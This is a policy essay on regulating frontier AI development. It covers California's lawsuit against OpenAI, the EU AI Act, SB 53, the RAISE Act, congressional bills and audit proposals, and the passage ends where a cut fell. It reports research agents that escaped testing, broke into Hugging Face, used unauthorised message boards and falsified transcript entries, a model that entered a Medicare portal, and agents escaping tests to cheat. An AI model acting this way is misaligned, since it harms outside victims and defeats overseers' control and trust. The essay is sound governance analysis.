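On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two existing laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other law lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is roughly a condition that harms or endangers a whole community. The state argues that unsafe tests endanger anyone with a computer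 connected to the internet. Bonta's office adds in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

Neither claim depends on a rule written for AI, but most of the allegations concern development practices. California alleges that OpenAI:

- tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight;
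- omitted or removed, during experiments, the protections it puts in its public models;
- ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources;
- broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak;
- told customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments.

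Removing safeguards is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, because testers need a model that does not refuse to hack in order to measure how well it can. But a developer that removes them has more reason to secure the test environment and watch it closely. The allegation about ignored signs is therefore more serious, and staff messages and dated alerts could prove it.

The last allegation may be the easiest to prove because the state can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal policies and practices. A misleading promise about secure testing could violate the law even if no agent had reached Hugging Face.

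Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes Bonta as calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint refers only to losses of control, which might include agents that did no damage outside the company, so the 80 incidents may not all be as serious as the attack. California says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

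California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose civil penalties. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state also wants the company to give up profits from the practices at issue. Barmann says the state also seeks damages, but the title of the complaint does not list them. The lawsuit is better suited to changing how OpenAI tests its models than to compensating Hugging Face.

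Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The company also says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the state's complaint about the subpoenas.

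Other companies appear to have the same problem. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These incidents may help OpenAI show that it met the industry's standard, but they also make the attack easier to foresee, since a company cannot easily call a danger unexpected if all its competitors have identified it.

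Bonta has also anticipated the argument that the agents acted on their own, objecting that nobody should "pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). He is right that an AI agent cannot pay a fine or change a test. But holding OpenAI responsible for its agents does not settle how much care the company owed.

### Why the Medicare breach calls for a reporting duty

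On 18 June, nearly three weeks before the events that METR studied, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted part of an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

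The model had been researching public healthcare costs. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the government found the model had accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said the model reached combined health statistics and internal file names. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server, but investigators were still examining this in late September and OpenAI's account did not confirm it. Neither the government nor OpenAI had found evidence that the model reached anyone's personal records.

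A damages claim would therefore probably be small. The delay was a separate problem, because for 84 days the agency could not use OpenAI's information to look for altered files, preserve its own logs or close the gap. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected and that Albanese complained to Altman about the late disclosure. Albanese said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

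A duty to report incidents would apply even if the intrusion turned out to be harmless. It would also help other potential victims. If OpenAI had detected the Medicare breach at once and told a regulator, both would have known before July that its research models could enter systems without permission. That knowledge might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would have been a reason to check other tests.

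To judge whether OpenAI broke such a duty, a regulator would need to know both when the breach happened and when the company discovered it. If the deadline started only on discovery, a company that monitored its agents badly could report months after the breach and still comply. A useful rule would therefore require reasonable monitoring as well as prompt reports like those under the EU's AI Act. Such a rule would not guarantee that the recipient would respond quickly. Emails and text messages revealed delays in Canberra too, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

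### Would liability for the break-in be enough?

Even if all of California's factual allegations are true, the law may not need a rule on testing. Unauthorised access is itself a harmful result. Courts already impose strict liability for some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. If they treated tests of hacking agents the same way, Hugging Face would only have to prove that OpenAI's agents broke in and how much the break-in cost. A regulator would not have to write testing rules that might be outdated within months.

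Another lawsuit applies existing law to a wider group of developers. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They cite results such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to Georgia's vote-count data without paying. They also argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their models, so their case also concerns development practices. Unlike Bonta, they are private plaintiffs and must show that they lost money or property because of a violation.

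The argument for holding providers accountable for results depends on strict liability. American hacking law mainly targets intentional access, and OpenAI can say that nobody at the company intended the break-in. In an ordinary negligence claim, the court would have to examine the test in much the same detail as a regulator would. Several US senators want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, partly to give companies a stronger incentive to prevent rogue attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

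Even strict liability works poorly if victims do not discover who harmed them. Suppose better isolation for tests would cost a developer $5 million and prevent 50 break-ins, each costing a victim $200,000. The precaution is worth buying, because the victims would otherwise lose $10 million. But if only ten victims trace the break-in to the developer, the developer expects to pay $2 million and has a financial reason to do nothing. A duty to report every break-in would correct this and leave the developer free to decide how to run its tests.

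Reporting would not solve the problem of harm too large for anyone to pay for. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If an agent damaged a power grid, a judgment for the full loss could bankrupt the developer and still leave most victims unpaid. The case for requiring precautions in advance is much stronger for tests that could lead to such damage than for tests that could lead to a small intrusion into a statistics website.

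### Evidence that would help decide

OpenAI's full list of incidents would be the best starting point for weighing liability for results against rules on testing and reporting. If most of the incidents harmed outsiders who noticed and could identify the cause, liability could cover them. The rules would matter more if most incidents ended inside OpenAI, or if victims learned of them only from the company. Hugging Face alerted OpenAI in one of the two best-known cases, and OpenAI alerted Australia in the other.

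A comparison between developers would also help. If companies with stronger isolation and constant monitoring had far fewer escapes in similar tests, a regulator could require those precautions with some confidence. If escapes were just as common whatever the companies did, a testing rule might add paperwork without preventing them, and the choice would be between making developers pay for every break-in and prohibiting the most dangerous tests.

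Researchers could also study whether the threat of paying damages changes what companies do, by comparing the number of incidents per thousand test runs before and after the lawsuits. They would have to adjust for better monitoring, because a company that starts watching its agents more closely will probably find more incidents at first.

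## Laws that regulate how frontier models are developed

The EU, California and New York have passed laws on how companies develop frontier models. These laws require developers to write a plan for managing severe risks, follow it, and report certain incidents, but leave most of the details to the developers. Governments used the same approach for meat plants and chemical factories long before AI, and research on those industries helps explain when this approach works.

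### When to require a plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three kinds of rule. A technology-based rule for a meat plant might specify the refrigeration equipment, while a performance-based rule might limit the salmonella in the finished product. A management-based rule requires the plant to work out where contamination could occur, set a limit at each of those points, check that the limits are met, and keep records for inspectors.

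A performance-based rule works well if the government can measure the harm cheaply. A technology-based rule works well if firms operate in similar ways and their methods rarely change. Management-based rules make the most sense when neither condition holds, because firms then know much more than the government about their own risks. Meat plants, for example, vary widely, and some have to ship their products before laboratory results arrive.

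*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI is a good candidate for this approach. General-purpose models have many uses and change quickly, so a uniform design rule or test would miss important risks. The paper still accepts fixed tests for narrow products, such as AI-assisted brakes in cars.

The argument is stronger for some AI harms than for others. A regulator can estimate how often a chatbot falsely accuses people of crimes by asking it about thousands of real people, but it can't wait for enough AI-assisted biological attacks to calculate a rate. Frontier developers are also more alike than meat plants. There are only about five of them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), and they use similar methods. The best reason not to prescribe those methods is that they may be out of date within months.

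Management-based rules can be specific. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues reject a fixed numerical limit on how differently a general-purpose model may treat different groups, because fairness depends on how people use the model. They would require developers to disclose whom they supply, and would require the businesses that use the models to evaluate the effects. A regulator can check whether a company met these requirements without knowing every use of the model in advance.

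### Why firms may avoid looking for risks

Coglianese and Lazer also model a firm's incentives. The firm first decides whether to write a plan, which has a cost, and then whether to carry it out. Carrying out the plan loses the firm money if the safety measures cost more than they save. The firm will follow the plan only if any net loss is smaller than the penalty it expects for ignoring the plan.

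If M is positive, the government may only need to require firms to plan. Massachusetts required factories that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to look for ways to use less, but not to act on what they found. In one survey, about 80% of the facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The results are self-reported, and the firms may have chosen the cheapest projects, but they suggest that some firms had never looked for such projects before the requirement.

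If M is negative, the government has to enforce the plan as well. But this can discourage firms from looking for problems. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of discovering an improvement that saves it $1 million, so the search is worth $100,000 on average. If there is also a 10% chance of discovering a hazard that the government would make the firm spend $2 million to fix, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, even before the cost of the search. The firm would not search unless it had to, and then it would be tempted to hide what it found. The regulator therefore needs access to the firm's data and enough expertise to tell whether the firm looked properly.

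AI developers have some commercial reasons to plan for risks, since customers dislike systems that leak data or delete files. They have much weaker reasons to delay a profitable launch over a small chance of a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. A law that only required them to write a plan would probably do little about severe risks.

### Shavell's case for combining regulation and liability

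A government could also leave safety to the courts. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that should determine how much it relies on them. Liability works better when companies know more than officials about their risks, because companies that face damages choose their own precautions. It also usually costs less to administer, since courts don't have to examine companies that harm nobody. Regulation works better when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, or when victims may never sue.

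Developers of frontier models know far more about them than officials do, which favours liability. But a catastrophe could bankrupt a developer, and victims may not know who was responsible, as with the Medicare breach. Both problems favour regulation. The administrative cost of regulation matters less than in most industries because a regulator has few companies to inspect.

By contrast, if the dentist finds out about the false accusation, she knows which chatbot made it, and the provider can afford to compensate her. Shavell's factors therefore support using mainly liability to address invented convictions and mainly regulation to address biological weapons.

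A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. A regulator that cannot tell how dangerous each firm is will ask too much of some and too little of others. Liability gives the more dangerous firms a reason to take more care, but not a strong enough one if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. When the two are combined, a minimum standard prevents the worst carelessness, and liability encourages firms with greater risks to exceed it. The standard can then be lower than it would need to be under regulation alone.

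Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that regulators usually check compliance whether or not harm has occurred, while courts consider negligence only after harm occurs. Courts therefore have fewer cases and can examine each one more closely. This advantage is of little use if the first harm is catastrophic.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

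The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act relaxes the documentation duties for open-source models unless they pose systemic risks.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models from theft.

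A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Its chapter on safety and security takes them through the following steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It must also look for other systemic risks.
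2. **Evaluate the model.** It combines tests with other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. It normally has to involve independent evaluators, with some exceptions.
3. **Decide what is acceptable.** It sets criteria in advance, such as a level of capability the model must not reach without stronger safeguards, and leaves a margin for error.
4. **Reduce the risks.** It might filter training data, restrict access or improve security. If the risk is still unacceptable, it may not go ahead.
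5. **Report.** It gives the AI Office its overall framework and a report on each model, and later reports any serious incidents.

The third step gives developers the most freedom. One developer might decide to stop if a model could help a novice with even one difficult stage of making a biological weapon. Another might stop only if the model could help with all the difficult stages. Both might follow their written criteria faithfully, but the second would release more dangerous models. The AI Office can object to weak criteria, but it needs the expertise to explain what is wrong with them.

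Coglianese and Lazer describe a similar arrangement for food, where binding rules are general and optional guidance supplies the details. A developer may reject the Code but must then show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

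### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission could not fine anybody under these rules during their first year, but it has been able to since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them. These powers were a more important change for model developers than the 2026 amendments that introduced the nudification ban, since those dealt mainly with AI systems and their uses.

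The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

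In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the report, says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. No fine or restriction appears to have followed by early December.

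*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI describes its main model as a research prototype. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase suggests a planned trial rather than an accidental escape. The Commission would have a better argument that the Act applies if agents based on a released model took part, or if the incident showed that OpenAI's general safety framework was inadequate for models it already sold.

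If the exclusion does apply, the Act has a serious gap. A company would have to manage the risks of a model it sells but could test a more dangerous one under weaker rules. Lawmakers presumably assumed that a model in a laboratory could not harm outsiders, which was reasonable for most software when they wrote the exclusion.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California lawmakers first passed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and then amended it to resemble SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how companies comply with it.

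Both states impose their main duties on large frontier developers, defined as companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold.

| | EU's AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
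| Who has the main duties | Developers of models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| What they must publish | A summary of training data and, under the Code, summaries of risk documents where necessary | A risk framework and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same as in California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | No undue delay under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
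| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Standard for judging the company | The Act's requirements, applied through the developer's own risk criteria | Mainly its own framework, and whether its statements were misleading | Mainly its own framework, and whether its statements were misleading |

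California's SB 53 requires a company's framework to explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators, secures its models and responds to incidents. The company must review the framework every year and publish any significant change, with reasons, within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. These employees may be the only people who can tell the state that a company's practices differ from its published framework.

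Unlike the EU's Act, SB 53 clearly covers some risks from models that a company has not released. A large developer must address catastrophic risk from its internal use of models in its framework, and must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk.

The state laws cover a much narrower set of harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that under both state laws this harm must come from a single incident. False accusations against 50,000 people in separate incidents would not count, and neither would slow harm to many users' mental health.

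The duty to report is also narrow. Most incidents that companies must report involve actual harm. In California, for example, a company must report losing control of a model if this causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The attack on Hugging Face caused no physical injuries. The agents' falsified transcript entries might count as deception, but they seem to have been easy to notice. OpenAI could therefore argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack, and it would have an even stronger argument about the Medicare breach. SB 53 needs a better definition of a reportable incident, since it does not clearly cover either of these. The EU's Code can require a developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days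 of becoming aware of it.

### Are the penalties large enough?

Coglianese and Lazer's model shows why the difference in penalties matters. In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework requires another six weeks of safety work, a delay that would cost the developer $200 million. If regulators detect one in five breaches, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion for following the framework to be cheaper.

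The EU could impose such a fine on a company with a worldwide turnover of more than about $33 billion. California would have to prove more than a thousand separate violations to do the same. A company might still obey SB 53 because a proven breach would damage its reputation or help people who sue it, but the law's own penalties are small compared with the value of an early launch.

This may partly explain why California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on older, general laws. SB 53 may be more useful for obtaining evidence for such lawsuits than for punishing anyone.

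### Early evidence on compliance

Neither the AI Office nor California appears to have published figures on how many developers meet their duties. A count of published frameworks would show little about compliance, since a company can publish a framework and ignore it. More useful figures would include how many planned tests companies completed before launch, how many models they delayed, and how long they took to report incidents after discovering them.

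An early dispute over SB 53 shows how hard it can be to apply the law even to a single case. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. It replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it had no evidence that the model could.

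A regulator would have to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant before deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Companies will now be tempted to write more cautious and less specific sentences. California could reduce that temptation by interpreting ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with standard contracts.

There is better data on food safety, though it is more than 20 years old. Three years after a US rule began requiring seafood companies to have plans for controlling hazards, most companies' plans still did not comply. Inspectors visited once a year and usually checked one product line. On about half of these visits, that line was not running, so they could examine only the paperwork.

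Meat inspectors were always at the plants, but many lacked the training to judge the plans. Officials in the two largest inspection offices estimated that they would need up to five more years to review them all. Coglianese and Lazer took these results as a warning about the government's ability to supervise such rules.

The EU has far fewer companies to supervise but much harder plans to evaluate. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its powers began. A team that size could read every framework carefully, but it is less clear that it could also rerun difficult tests, examine incidents and keep up with several new models a month.

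### Companies that write their own rules

The main objection to all three regimes is that companies set the standards regulators use to judge them. A company with a strict framework can break the law by missing one of its own targets, while a careless competitor with a vague framework complies. A company could also weaken its framework shortly before a launch. In California, it would have to publish and explain the change but would not need the state's approval.

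Supporters can reply that regulators do not know enough to write better rules. In 2023, few officials would have thought to regulate message boards for AI agents. A fixed list of tests could encourage companies to prepare their models only for those tests. Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies. If one developer promises to stop at a lower level of danger, lawmakers can ask why the rest do not. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and implement such frameworks.

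This reply justifies flexibility about difficult questions, such as how to measure whether a model could assist a terrorist, but not leaving everything to the company. Governments already know enough to require a developer to isolate tests of hacking agents, keep logs that the agents cannot alter, and report intrusions within days. They could also bar a company from relaxing its framework for a model it has already started testing.

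US food regulation combines these approaches. Meat plants write their own safety plans, but the Department of Agriculture also tests their products against limits for *E. coli* and salmonella. The department does not rely on those limits alone, because inspectors can test only a small number of samples. AI regulators could likewise add a few fixed requirements without prescribing the whole development process.

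The objection is also weaker for the EU than for the American states. The AI Office can ask for more information, test a model itself and require stronger measures, so a developer cannot be sure that following its own framework will be enough. The practical effect depends on whether the office is willing to reject a major company's framework, which it does not appear to have done publicly.

### Proposals in Congress

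A federal law could make the state laws much less important. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (June 2026) identified three state laws on frontier developers that a federal discussion draft might override. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

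The FRONTIER Act developed from that draft in July. It would have required risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have allowed the government to suspend a model's development or deployment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

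By early December there were three main proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of them would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

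The MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so it is the closest of the three to existing state laws.

The MONITOR Act would require a company to get permission before releasing a model, whereas SB 53 lets it release one unless someone shows that it broke the law. Under an approval requirement, whether a company delays a release depends less on the size of later fines. But approval before release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the main model was an unreleased prototype. The SAFE AI Act would help more in such cases because it would require testing before a company deploys a model internally as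 well as before release, though the tests themselves would also need rules.

The bills also differ on who does the testing. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a different proposal, argues that government assessments could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs. It also warns that an approval requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with new models. The experience with meat inspectors supports both points, because constant access helps only if the inspectors understand what they see.

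The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three on liability. Hashim and colleagues say it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could then seek compensation without proving that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. It is less clear whether a court would treat a false reply about the dentist as an "action" against her. Combining this liability with safety standards would follow Shavell's advice, provided government approval of a model did not protect its developer from lawsuits.

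The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of development, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These would be the most direct controls on development in any of the three bills. They would also be among the hardest to define, because a company might give a model a new capability by accident or discover it only after training.

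Anthropic's own proposal was much more lenient. A draft the company had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard would be difficult to meet before release, when the evidence consists mainly of test results. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording to make it more precise.

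Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties, and it has just one Republican backer. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the main requirements would apply from the second half of 2028. Until then, most of the binding duties on development would still come from the state laws and the EU's rules.

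## Proposals to audit AI companies' development practices

Two of the three bills in Congress would rely on independent organisations to check developers' work. An organisation that only tests a finished model learns how it behaves on the day of the test. A third-party audit of development practices can also cover the training records, the decision to release the model, the security of its weights and the models that staff use inside the company. Auditors can interview employees and ask whether anyone objected to the launch date.

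Auditors who tested only the public version of ChatGPT would not have encountered the research prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face. If they had asked what experiments were running and who was monitoring them, they might have learned about the agents' unauthorised message boards before July.

An audit that examines only end results can miss problems, even in a system much simpler than generative AI. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona. Women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired. The difference was not statistically significant, so an audit of the overall result would have found no disparity. When the researchers examined each stage of the process, they found five disparities. The ratio between the sexes' shortlisting rates was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs, and American regulators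 generally treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. The study examined hiring rather than AI development, but an auditor who sees only a model's final outputs can miss problems in the same way.

### Governance, model and application audits

An earlier proposal, *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024), would have independent auditors conduct three kinds of audit, covering the developer, the model and the products that other companies build with it. The last column of the table applies this scheme to the case of the dentist whom a chatbot falsely described as convicted of fraud.

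| Audit | What auditors examine | Access they need | In the dentist's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, responsibilities and records of design choices | Staff, facilities, internal documents and sometimes training data | Who decided that the rate of invented crimes was low enough |
| Model | Performance, leaks of training data and reactions to unexpected prompts | The model's parameters and its training data | How often the model invents crimes |
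| Application | A product's purpose, legality and effects over time | Usually the access that any business customer has | What a clinic-review website's chatbot tells patients |

The audits are supposed to inform one another. If the model auditor found that the model often invented crimes, the application auditor would check whether the operators of the clinic-review website had taken this into account. Records of the website's errors would go to the developer, and the governance auditor would check that the developer used them to improve the model. Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits of every developer but use application audits more selectively.

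They also distinguish compliance audits, which compare a company with a fixed standard, from risk audits, which look for problems without working from a fixed list. They favour risk audits for developers and general-purpose models, and compliance audits for narrower products such as a medical chatbot.

The blueprint deliberately does not specify who should do the audits. It lists five options, ranging from an international organisation to private firms that the developer chooses and pays, and recommends more research. It also includes no way to grade how thorough an audit was. One governance auditor might spend a week reading policies while another spends a year comparing them with internal logs. If both reached favourable conclusions, a customer who saw only those conclusions could not tell which audit was more thorough.

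### Auditing the whole company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) try to solve that problem in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their proposal has 48 authors, who do not all endorse every part of it. Several work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would probably benefit if audits became common, so their claims about demand and cost deserve a careful look.

They want auditors to do two jobs with access to non-public information: verify what a company says about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover four categories of risk:

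- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development or sexual deepfakes;
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent that permanently deletes important files;
- failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights or customers' data;
- emergent social phenomena, meaning harms that develop as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

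The last category would include the deaths at issue in *Garcia* and *Raine*. According to the paper, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act omit this category, while the EU's Code of Practice partly includes it. An audit limited to compliance with the state laws would therefore miss the main danger alleged in those lawsuits.

The dentist's position is less certain. Brundage and colleagues compared their categories with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI or cause very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. An auditor might also dismiss a single invented conviction as too minor. A rate of 50 false accusations a day would be harder to dismiss, but the auditor would have to measure it first.

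The proposed audits would cover the whole company because a correct finding about one part can be misleading about the rest. The best-known product may be safe while a more dangerous model runs internally. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out in small steps when it works as an agent. A company may also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without any of the filters.

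Auditors would examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a great many chips. If a tenth of the company's computing power is missing from its records, the auditors should ask what it was used for.

### Four levels of assurance

The proposal's most useful idea is a scale of AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, auditors need more time and access, and rely less on the company's word. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

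| Level | Time and access | What a favourable result means | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; outside access to several versions of a system, with filters on or off, plus a few internal documents and interviews | The auditors found no glaring problems in that system, but they relied heavily on the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months; a partial view of the models' inner workings, samples of logs, decision records and interviews across departments | Direct evidence supports the claims in the areas examined, though deliberate concealment could escape notice | $1 million or more |
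| 3: high | Several years; full access to models, training data and relevant internal messages, with continuous monitoring | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; also tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and surprise inspections by several teams | The conclusion should hold even if the company tries hard to deceive the auditors | Several million dollars a year |

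Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Cost alone is not a good argument against their recommendation, because a $1 million audit would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to have the main duties under California's and New York's laws.

To see what the levels add, suppose a developer claims, "We tested this model for cyber misuse before release." An afternoon spent testing an early version would make this true, so the auditors first need a more precise claim. The developer then says that it gave the final version 500 hacking tasks in May, that the model solved 30, and that company rules allowed release if the model solved fewer than 50. The model went on sale on 1 June.

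At level 1, the auditors spend three weeks reading the test report and giving the model their own hacking tasks. If the model solves a similar share of these tasks as it did in the reported test, the reported result is plausible. But the auditors rely on the company to tell them when the test took place and which version of the model it used.

At level 2, auditors rerun some of the 500 tasks, inspect a sample of the logs and check that the version on sale is the one the company tested. They also read the records of the release decision and ask staff how the company made it. The auditors might discover that the company ran the test three times and reported only the best result, but they would probably not notice if somebody had removed the other two results from the files.

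Level 3 would make such a deception much harder, because the auditors could read internal messages about the test and follow the release decision as managers made it. Records of computing use should reveal any large undisclosed training run. Monitoring software would alert the auditors if the model changed after June, because the May result might then no longer apply. The company could still fool the auditors by tampering with the monitoring software.

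At level 4, several independent teams would inspect the chips and records with little or no notice. To cheat undetected, the company would need a method that the designers of the checks had not considered.

Even then, nobody would have established that 50 was a sensible limit. An auditor can be almost certain that a company followed its own rule even if the rule was reckless. To judge the rule, the auditor needs an outside standard, and frontier AI has no generally accepted, detailed audit criteria. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining regulations, industry practice, companies' own promises and criteria from experts. Until those criteria exist, many audits will have the same weakness as SB 53, which holds a developer mainly to its own framework.

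### Secrets and missing records

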